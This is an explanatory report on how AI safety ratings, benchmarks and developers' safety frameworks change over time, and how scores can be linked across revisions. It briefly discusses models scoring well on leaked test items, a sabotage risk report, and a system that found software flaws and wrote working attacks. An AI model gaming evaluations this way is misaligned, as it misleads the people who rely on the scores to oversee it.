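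An AI judge can also work on one type of material and fail on another. Mistral Small 3.2 gave nearly all research proposals the same score but could still tell good code from bad. A judge that has proved reliable on chat answers therefore needs a new test before it grades the actions of agents.

To catch such failures, a rating body can have people grade a random sample of new cases in every round, including cases that the AI judge marked as safe. If the human graders and the judge increasingly disagree on new cases while the judge's scores on the old files stay the same, the likely cause is new behaviour that the judge does not detect. The body should then add examples of that behaviour to its test files and revise or replace the judge. It should also keep the old files to measure how much the new judge differs from the old one.

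## Comparing scores after the indicators change

When a rating body changes what it scores, its scores can become hard to compare over time, even if its reviewers are as strict as before. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, gave developers an average score of 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The index changed how it collected evidence in 2024, and in 2025 it changed most of its indicators and many of the companies it scored, so the rise and fall in the average may not mean that developers became more open and then less so.

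### What lies behind the index's rise and fall

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept all 100 indicators from 2023 but changed how the information was collected. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked each company to write a report addressing the indicators. The 2024 index found gains of 6 to 7 points in each of the three domains: the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Wan and colleagues attribute much of this rise to information that companies first published in these reports, which earned three developers (AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer) about half their points. Some companies might have been just as willing to disclose such information in 2023 if the researchers had asked.

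The changes in 2025 were much larger. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers derived 36 from earlier indicators, by modifying, splitting or merging them, and wrote 55 new ones. Five developers left the index and four joined. Nine were in both editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67–75 | 66 | Company |
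| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |

AI21 Labs has a score range for 2024 because *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the summary by Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, reports only that the company's score fell by less than 10 points.

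These scores make it possible to split the fall in the average into three steps:

| Group | Average score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 58 | |
| The nine that returned, in 2024 | 54.4–55.3 | −2.7 to −3.6 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 | −5.2 to −6.1 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

About two thirds of the 17-point fall therefore comes from companies leaving and joining. The developers that left had scored above average, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5.

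The remaining 5 or 6 points combine the companies' conduct, the new indicators and a change in the evidence. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers wrote Anthropic's and Mistral's in 2025 because those companies did not. In 2025, reports by companies averaged 54 points and reports by the researchers averaged 25. Companies that decline to write a report are less open in general, which explains part of this gap. They scored 3.5 on average, compared with 4.6 for the others, on six indicators that anyone can check from public material, such as whether a company has released its model's weights. That difference is much smaller than the overall gap, and the rest of the gap probably reflects information that only the companies could supply.

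The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years lost only one or two points on average. That figure depends heavily on IBM, which gained 31 points, and Writer, which gained 16. The other five companies' scores all fell. Mistral's 37-point drop accounts for about 4 of the 5 or 6 points that the nine companies lost on average. With so few companies and such large changes in both directions, the average is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

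The choice of model also affects a company's score, because the index scores each company on one flagship model. Mistral's disclosures covered an open-weight model, Mistral 7B, in 2024 and a closed one, Medium 3, in 2025. A company can thus lose points when its flagship is closed, even if it keeps releasing open models.

The nine unchanged indicators allow the cleanest comparison. Wan and colleagues looked at what companies disclosed on them over time, but published examples instead of total scores. Some companies withdrew information they had previously disclosed. For example, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplies its computing power. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. These are losses of openness under either set of indicators.

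Wan and colleagues do not report rescoring the 2024 evidence with the 2025 indicators, so readers cannot tell how much harder or easier the new set is. The drop in the returning companies' scores overstates how much their conduct worsened if the new set is harder, and understates it if the new set is easier. If the set is harder, their conduct may even have improved. The index supports the claim that particular companies withdrew particular information, but not that the industry became 17 points less transparent.

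### The case for a harder test

The researchers had good reasons to rewrite the indicators. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) said that later editions would adjust them as the industry and its regulation changed. By 2025, developers were using far more synthetic data and releasing agents, which the original indicators did not cover.

Wan and colleagues also argue that some old indicators rewarded useless disclosures. A company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". The new indicator requires the company to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. A company that claims outsiders can reproduce its tests now also has to publish the code and prompts. Only AI21 Labs and IBM did this for their capability tests.

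Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies now have to describe only their five largest sources of each kind of data, instead of every source. A company that lacks information, such as how much energy its cloud provider used, can earn the point by saying so and naming the provider. The researchers also gave companies a model answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's disclosures follow that format. Some of IBM's 31-point gain may therefore come from clearer instructions.

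The new indicators may well give a better picture of what companies disclose, but the researchers published a comparison with 2024 without measuring how the new indicators affected scores. Educational testing has standard methods for this, known as linking, which convert scores from one version of a scale to another.

### Double scoring

The most direct form of linking is double scoring, in which the rating body scores the same evidence with both versions. Suppose a developer scored 60 on the old version. The rating body then:

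1. takes the evidence behind the 60 and scores it with the new indicators, which gives 45
2. collects new evidence a year later and scores it with the new indicators, which gives 40
3. compares the two scores for the same evidence (60 and 45), which puts the effect of the new version at 15 points
4. compares the two scores on the same version (45 and 40), which puts the effect of the developer's conduct at 5 points

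A reader who saw only the published 60 and 40 would have thought that the developer had become much worse.

The body could also score the new evidence with the old indicators. Suppose this gives 58:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| First year's evidence | 60 | 45 |
| Second year's evidence | 58 | 40 |

The developer's conduct got worse by 2 points under the old standard and by 5 under the new one. Both figures are correct, and they may differ because the developer cut back mainly on things that only the new indicators cover, such as the oversight of agents. A rating body should therefore state which version it used to measure conduct, or publish all four scores.

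Double scoring can make old scores too low when the old evidence doesn't cover the new indicators. Nobody asked companies in 2024 for an organisation chart, so a company that would have supplied one would get no point for it when researchers rescored its old report. This would exaggerate the effect of the new version and hide part of any decline in conduct. The transparency index has 55 new indicators, so the error could be large.

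A rating body can keep its scores comparable by collecting evidence for both the old and new indicators in the year of the change. For the transparency index, this would have meant asking each company 191 questions, because the two sets share only nine. That is a lot to ask when participation is already falling. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the developers it contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, and 30% in 2025. The researchers could have reduced the burden by asking both sets of questions of only a few willing companies, but the results would apply less reliably to the rest.

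### Anchor items

If double scoring everything is too expensive, a rating body can keep some indicators unchanged and use them as anchors. The statistical models used to correct for strict reviewers also estimate how difficult each indicator is to satisfy. The scale for these estimates often has an arbitrary zero point and unit, which each edition's analysis can set differently. An anchor's estimated difficulty may therefore differ between editions even though its real difficulty is the same. These differences show how the two scales relate.

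The mean-sigma method finds a straight-line conversion that gives the anchors the same average difficulty and the same spread on both scales. If *θ* is a developer's estimated quality, then

*θ*(old) = *A* × *θ*(new) + *B*

where *A* is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties on the old scale divided by their standard deviation on the new one, and

*B* = mean difficulty (old) − *A* × mean difficulty (new)

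Here is an invented case with four anchors:

| Anchor | Difficulty on old scale | Difficulty on new scale |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety framework | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Names its outside testers | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Publishes results of tests for dangerous abilities | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Reports serious incidents | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| **Mean** | **0.5** | **0.0** |
| **Standard deviation** | **1.118** | **0.894** |

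*A* is 1.118 / 0.894 = 1.25, and *B* is 0.5 − 1.25 × 0 = 0.5. Suppose a developer had a quality of 1.2 on the old scale and has 0.8 on the new one. The 0.8 converts to 1.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.5 on the old scale, so the developer has improved by 0.3, even though the unconverted number fell.

The method assumes that the anchors have not become easier or harder relative to the other indicators. Suppose a new law requires every developer to report serious incidents, which lowers the fourth anchor's difficulty on the new scale from 1.2 to −1.2. If the other three estimates stay the same, *A* becomes 1.69 and *B* becomes 1.51, and the developer's 0.8 converts to about 2.9 instead of 1.5. A rating body should therefore plot the anchors' old difficulties against the new ones and remove any that lie far from the line.

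More anchors make the conversion less sensitive to any one of them. Test designers often want anchors to make up at least a fifth of a test and to cover the same mix of subjects as the whole test. The nine unchanged indicators make up less than a tenth of the transparency index. A company that withdraws one disclosure loses one of only nine anchor points, so the anchor score is a very coarse measure of its conduct. The 36 derived indicators could help, but only if scorers first checked that the changes in wording did not change which companies earn each point.

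### Joining tests through shared models

The best-documented recent examples of linking in AI involve capability scores rather than safety ratings. A model with a higher score can do more, which may make it more dangerous. These examples are useful here only for showing how linking works with real data.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into its Capabilities Index. Few models have taken all of the tests. Older models took tests that are now too easy, and newer ones often skip them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how to put them on one scale. They model the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

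score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* a slope, which is high if the questions on the benchmark are all about equally hard. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Three models take them:

- An older model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0.
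- A middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2. It also takes the hard one and scores 50%, so the difficulty of the hard benchmark is 2.
- A newer model scores 73% on the hard benchmark. This is what the formula gives for a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, so its capability is 3.

The newest model is 3 units above the oldest. They never took the same test, but the middle model links them. Ho and colleagues estimate all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They leave out models with three or fewer scores, which would contribute little to the links.

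The data determine only the relative positions of models and benchmarks, so someone has to choose the zero point and the unit. Ho and colleagues do this by giving one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch's public index instead fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If a new analysis put these two at 1.8 and 2.6, for example, Epoch would multiply every capability by 25 and add 85. Every other model's score can change when Epoch adds a benchmark.

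A rating body can use developers to link two editions of a safety rating, just as models can link two benchmarks, but it has to double-score each developer by applying both versions of the indicators to the same case file. This is necessary because a released model can be given a new test a year later in exactly the same form, while a developer's staff, products and policies will have changed by then and only its old case file stays the same.

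Linking also assumes that one number describes each model adequately. Ho and colleagues found that their formula predicted most scores well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a geography benchmark that uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A developer can be just as uneven, with thorough model testing but a poor whistleblowing policy. If a new edition adds five indicators on testing, that developer's score will rise compared with those of other companies, and a conversion formula can't be used to determine whether it should.

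### Carrying over a threshold

A rating body that needs to convert only a grade threshold can choose the new one so that the same share of cases lies above it. *Frontier Lag*, a study of more than 18,000 academic papers on AI, uses this method. It assigns papers a capability gap on Epoch's index, then repeats parts of its analysis on Chatbot Arena, which is based on users' votes, and on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. The threshold at the same percentile was 94.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 5.0 on the Artificial Analysis index. The Artificial Analysis index covered only 55% of the papers, but two of the study's main results kept the same direction.

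The method requires no formula, and it works even if the relationship between the two scales is not a straight line. But a rating body can easily misuse it. Suppose three of nine developers had a B or better on the old version. If the body scores the same evidence with the new indicators and sets the threshold so that three developers again have a B or better, it has converted the threshold correctly. If it instead sets the threshold this way using the following year's evidence, three developers will get a B or better even if all nine have become less safe. The body would then be grading developers against each other rather than against a fixed standard, perhaps without noticing.

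### METR's two revisions

METR tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks by themselves. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR replaced the first version of this measure with Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The new version updated 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used system.

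METR re-estimated 14 models and published old and new values side by side. The models themselves had not changed, so any difference came from the new version or from chance:

| Model | Old version (minutes) | New version (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

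The revision lowered the older model's horizon and raised the newer ones', so no single factor would convert all the old values to new ones. It also cut the horizon's estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, which made progress look faster.

METR also checked how much of the difference came from the software. It ran five models on the old tasks with both systems, and three on the new tasks with both. For OpenAI's o3, this gives all four combinations:

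| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

Changing the tasks first adds 22 minutes, and then changing the software adds 3. Changing the software first subtracts 16 minutes, and then changing the tasks adds 41. Some of this difference is probably noise, because each value's confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. METR concluded that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. It also acknowledged that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the quantity it measures has changed slightly.

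Readers can easily mistake such a revision for news about AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a post by an outside reader, described the faster estimates as the update's most relevant news for people who follow AI. The familiar doubling time of about 196 days covered the whole period since 2019, while the new figure of 89 days covered only the period since 2024. The old version already gave 109 days for that later period, so 87 days of the 107-day difference come from looking at a more recent period and only 20 from the new version.

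METR could not re-estimate every model because some were no longer available and the oldest would have needed major changes to the software. To continue the long-term trend, METR combined the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new values for later models. It had run two other models on the new tasks shortly before their developer withdrew them. Company documents and their older versions can also disappear from websites, so a rating body should save its evidence before it plans any revision.

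The second revision corrected a mistake. METR estimates each horizon by fitting a curve that shows how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explained in March that its software had penalized steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed at most tasks in the suite, so a curve that is too flat falls to 50% too late and exaggerates the horizon. Weak models fail most tasks, and their curves fall to 50% too early. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

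METR could apply the correction to every model because it had kept the result of every attempt. If it had kept only the published horizons, nobody could have recalculated them accurately. A rating body needs to keep the score on each indicator for the same reason.

Revising a scale also affects scales that others have linked to it. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts their capability scores to METR's time horizons. It gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 181 minutes, while METR's old version gave 138 and its new version 214. The formula was based on old values, so anyone who wants to predict the new horizons should refit it.

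### When linking fails

No conversion can make two versions comparable if they measure different things. On the transparency index, Meta scored 60 and IBM 64 in 2024, but Meta scored 31 and IBM 95 in 2025. A smooth conversion from the old scale to the new one cannot separate two similar scores that widely, so either the companies' conduct diverged sharply or the two versions measure different kinds of openness. Across all nine companies scored in both years, the correlation between the 2024 and 2025 scores is only about 0.5. Scoring the same evidence under both versions would show how much of the change comes from the indicators. If the two versions ranked the companies very differently, it would be better to start a new series than to publish a conversion.

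Linking also fails when the anchor questions end up in a model's training data, because the model can then score well on them without being more capable. Suppose leaked answers raise the new models' average score on the anchor questions by 10 percentage points. An analyst who trusts those scores will overestimate both the new models' capability and the difficulty of the new questions.

METR looked for this problem by comparing its public tasks, about 15% of the total, with its private ones. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' time horizons by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the tasks. The model is especially good at the type of optimisation problem found in several of the public tasks, so METR suspected that a handful of tasks had a large effect on the result.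 Even so, a result that depends so much on a few tasks would be a poor link between old and new scores.

Safety indicators are usually public, so developers can usually see them in advance. A company that publishes a whistleblowing policy because an indicator requires one has still improved. But if companies know which indicators will stay and concentrate on those, their scores on these anchor indicators would rise faster than the rest of their conduct improves. A conversion between old and new scores based on the anchors would then make the whole industry look better than it is. A rating body can reduce this risk by not announcing which indicators it will keep.

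The third problem is having too few developers. Suppose a rating body scores nine companies on both the old and new versions, and the change in score has a standard deviation of 15 points across them. The standard error of the average change is 15 / √9 = 5 points. If the average change is 15 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27. The body could say that the new version is harder, but not how much harder. With 100 companies the standard error would be 1.5 points, but no AI safety rating covers nearly that many.

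A small rating body can still score companies under both the old and new versions and report the two results for each company separately. Comparing them shows how the new version changed that company's score, and the finding does not have to be generalised to others. If the body scores every company in the index both ways, it does not need a conversion formula, although errors in individual scores remain.

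### An up-to-date test or a comparable one

Rating bodies could avoid these problems by never changing their indicators, but an unchanged test gradually stops being useful. METR's old suite had only 14 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and the best models were completing most of the suite. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. The new suite has 31 such tasks, which reduced that ratio to 2.3. METR gave up some comparability for a much more precise measurement of the models that matter most, but its progress report for February 2026 described the new suite as nearly saturated too (METR, 2026).

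Replacing the transparency index's indicators was less urgent. The average score in 2024 was 58 and the highest was 85, so the old indicators could still distinguish between companies. The argument for replacing them was that some no longer captured what readers needed to know. That is a good reason to change indicators, but the researchers could have spread the changes over several editions, or kept the old set for one more year alongside the new one.

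Spreading the changes over several revisions also has a drawback, because the errors of successive links accumulate. If each link has an independent standard error of 3 points, a comparison across one revision has an error of 3 points, and a comparison across five has an error of 3 × √5, or about 6.7 points. Frequent small revisions therefore make neighbouring editions easy to compare but distant ones difficult. A single large revision makes comparison across it very difficult but leaves other comparisons exact.

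A rating body can avoid part of this conflict by publishing two scores, one on all current indicators and one on a core that stays the same for many years. The full score would show how a company performs against current expectations, and the core score would show whether the company has changed. METR does something similar on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it keeps the old and new series available under separate labels. The Future of Life Institute could easily publish both scores, since it has added only two indicators in each of its last two editions. The transparency index could publish scores on its nine unchanged indicators for every year since 2023, though a core that small would show only large changes.

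The core has to contain indicators that will still matter in several years. Whether outside experts test a model before release is probably a better choice than whether a company describes the safety of its chatbot, because companies may soon sell mainly agents. Even a well-chosen core gradually covers less of what makes a developer safe. If the core score stays level while the full score falls, the company may be keeping its old safeguards but not adding those its newer systems need, or the rating body may have made the newer indicators harder to meet. Double scoring at each revision distinguishes these two explanations.

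## Audits against standards that developers and lawmakers revise

An auditor's verdict can change in meaning from year to year even if the auditor's method stays the same, because someone else can revise the standard. A rating body that revises its own indicators at least knows that it has changed its scale. In 2024 the AI developer Anthropic finished a round of tests for dangerous abilities three days after the three-month deadline in its own safety policy. It reported the lapse that October and extended the deadline to six months, so the same timing would comply with the new policy.

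### The same conduct under successive versions

Anthropic's document is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) keeps the old versions online with its reasons for changing them, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, ends with a log of the changes since 2023. Outsiders can therefore judge the same conduct under two versions:

| Conduct | Earlier version | Later version |
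|---|---|---|
| Anthropic finishes a round of tests three months and three days after the last | Breach (1.0, September 2023) | Compliant (2.0, October 2024) |
| Its "ASL-3" security measures would not stop a sophisticated insider from stealing a model | Breach (2.1, March 2025) | Compliant (2.2, May 2025) |
| It shows the complete risk report to 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest | Breach (3.3, May 2026) | Compliant (3.4, July 2026) |
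| It removes passages from a public risk report without disclosing that it has done so | Compliant (3.3) | Breach (3.4) |

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It extended the test interval because the short deadline led to rushed, lower-quality tests. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard because it thought criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing it, and because few employees could carry out such a theft. These reasons may be sound, but Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it first declared a model under ASL-3 protection, so the declaration covered fewer threats than it would have two weeks earlier.

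Revisions can also make a policy stricter, as the last row shows. Version 3.2 gave the power to approve outside reviewers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of revisions whether a policy has become weaker overall.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not assess results. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a reviewer covering the year to July 2026 would have to apply six, including the one in force before 24 February. A verdict of "compliant" for the whole year would mean little unless the reviewer listed which version applied to each decision.

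Some commitments also allow a company to comply in two ways. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards in line with the description in its latest risk report, or to track and report noteworthy deviations. It commits only to a "strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk. A reviewer who checks procedure could find the company compliant after it weakened a safeguard, provided it reported the change.

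Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. No outsider can block a change, although Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The company also keeps an archive of former safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method that finds weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as its public bug bounty does. The entry keeps the original wording, the target date of January 2027 and the company's claim to have met the goal in October 2026, so readers can check the claim against the original promise.

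### The missing cyber category

A revision can also remove a subject altogether. Anterola and colleagues compared the passages on cyberattacks in three companies' frameworks:

| Framework | Ability that counts as dangerous |
|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | To "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks"; exact threshold and safeguards undecided |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | No cyber category |
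| Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) | To give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025), "High" | To remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025), "Critical" | To find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

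Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still has no cyber threshold. The change removed only a promise in version 2.2 to keep studying the subject. Anthropic continues to test its models' cyber abilities, but the policy does not require it to add safeguards in response to any result.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to the system, although no cyber threshold in its policy required it to. An auditor who checked only for breaches of a cyber threshold would have reached the same verdict if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone.

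Google DeepMind has changed the basis for its thresholds. Its first framework, from May 2024, based them on particular feats, such as enabling an amateur to carry out a sophisticated and severe attack, while the 2025 version bases them on expected harm. OpenAI's thresholds are based on what a model can do, so the same model could be "High" at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Auditors could then correctly report that each company follows its own framework, even though only OpenAI would have to add safeguards.

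OpenAI has also changed what its "High" label means. Under its first framework, from December 2023, the company could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Since April 2025, "High" has described a model's ability before safeguards, and OpenAI can release such a model once it judges the safeguards sufficient. A released model labelled "High" can therefore comply with the 2025 framework, though it would have broken the 2023 rule if the label referred to the remaining risk.

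### Pledges that depend on competitors

The most disputed revisions concern promises to stop. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as a set of capability levels, each with safeguards meant to keep risk acceptable, together with a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 replaced this with commitments that depend on other companies. They apply once Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that can automate AI research, or is about to have one:

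| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| At least one such competitor has weak or unknown safeguards | No required delay, though it would "strongly consider" one |

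Suppose Anthropic holds back a model because it cannot yet show that the risk is contained. Three months later, a less careful competitor announces a similar one. Anthropic could then release its own model without improving any safeguards, and it would have complied with the policy throughout. An auditor could check whether Anthropic had recorded a belief that it had lost its lead, but would struggle to check whether that belief was true. Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

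Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If careful companies stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. As a check on this argument, the policy requires the company's board and the Trust to approve the risk report if it relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from everyone else's.

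OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm first that the danger has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind promised in 2024 to pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model approached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In its 2025 framework, it argues that safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones.

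The reviewers for the AI Safety Index called these changes a "moving goalpost". One of them wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", and the panel made similar complaints about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. But the texts also support the charge, since a promise that once depended mainly on Anthropic's own models now depends on its competitors as well.

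Whether the change was wise is a separate question. A unilateral pause could have the effect that Anthropic fears, but it could also put pressure on competitors and governments. A company that announces it will not stop alone gives up that pressure. Nobody has tested either prediction with a pause of this kind.

When a developer weakens a pledge in its framework, its grade from the Institute's panel can fall, because the panel grades the framework itself. The weaker pledge is also easier to keep, so a compliance auditor, who checks only whether the developer followed the framework, is less likely to find a breach. A falling grade and an unbroken record of compliance can therefore both be accurate.

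Conduct can also become stricter while the text stays the same, and a compliance audit cannot credit a company for doing more than its policy requires. In November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models, delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI for research on future models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the training delay as a precaution and not a response to a particular danger.

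### A threshold that Anthropic keeps rewording

The "highly capable" label depends on Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which the company has reworded repeatedly:

- **March 2025 (2.1):** two levels, one for fully automating the work of entry-level researchers and one for dramatically accelerating AI development
- **February 2026 (3.0):** AI compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one
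- **April 2026 (3.1):** the same, with a clarification that progress means the capabilities of AI systems and not the productivity of researchers
- **July 2026 (3.4):** a doubling of the pace of progress compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much

Since version 3.4, Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

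Under the July wording, the threshold is not crossed if AI does much of the work but progress does not speed up. Suppose a capability index rose by 15 points a year at its fastest before AI helped much. It rises by 15 points again this year, but would have risen by only 6 without AI because other sources of progress have slowed. AI has multiplied the pace by 2.5, so a reader of an earlier version might have thought the threshold was crossed. Under version 3.4 it is not, because the index is rising no faster than it did at its earlier peak.

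Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may well stay steady. This is a reasonable definition of that danger, but the threshold also determines when the commitments to delay apply and when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. A later threshold postpones both, even if Anthropic's models already do most of the research.

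The company has also found the threshold hard to apply. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of the two earlier levels, but conceded that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway. In a close case like this, an auditor needs to record the threshold's wording, the evidence, and the result under both the current and the previous wording.

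### Labels such as "very low"

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes about individual models, sum up some risks with labels such as "very low" and "low". Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards and of the overall level of risk, but it gives these labels no fixed definition, such as a probability or an amount of harm.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%. Without such a scale, a writer could call a 0.1% chance of catastrophe "very low" one year and a 1% chance "very low" the next, even though the risk had grown tenfold. A change from "very low" to "low" would be just as hard to interpret, because it could reflect a more dangerous model or a more cautious writer.

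A usable definition would also need to name the harm and the period. A 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe within a year is very different from a 1% chance over the model's lifetime. The definition would also have to specify whether the label covers all the risk from a model or only the risk it adds to that from competing models. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little. That helps readers distinguish the two, but a rating body should still not convert the labels into points as if they marked fixed distances on a scale.

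### What the laws and the accord measure against

Outside audits will add less stability than people might expect if the auditors apply a standard that changes. Auditors can apply the developer's own framework, a fixed public minimum, or "best practice" and the "state of the art".

California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, relies largely on developers' own frameworks, which large developers must publish and follow. If they materially change a framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law thus makes the framework enforceable but lets the developer revise it. Anthropic's own policy does not use the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so the company handles its SB 53 duties in separate documents. An auditor who finds Anthropic compliant with "its framework" therefore has to specify which one.

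SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Companies cannot revise these public minimums, though legislatures can. Even if the dollar threshold is never revised, inflation lowers its real value. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion would buy about a quarter less after ten years, so the laws would gradually cover smaller disasters.

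Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires independent audits. The Future of Life Institute lists it among new ways to hold companies accountable, but its panel warned that such laws matter only if officials enforce them rigorously and do not treat them as box-ticking. If auditors used a company's own framework, their standard would change with every revision described above. Using a public minimum instead would avoid those revisions, but the audit would not cover a company's broken promises that went beyond that minimum.

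The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify developers under risk-reduction plans the organisations wrote themselves. Two certified developers might therefore have met different standards. The 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and would have let people report auditors' misconduct, but it set no safety standard for developers.

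The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the European Commission can change through a formal procedure. Providers of such models must evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", a requirement that changes without a vote whenever researchers develop better methods. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

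Companies can show they meet these duties by following the Act's voluntary Code of Practice. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain that signatories must make someone responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risk and report the results to the board. The Code does not require an outside auditor for this task, so a company can assign it to its own staff.

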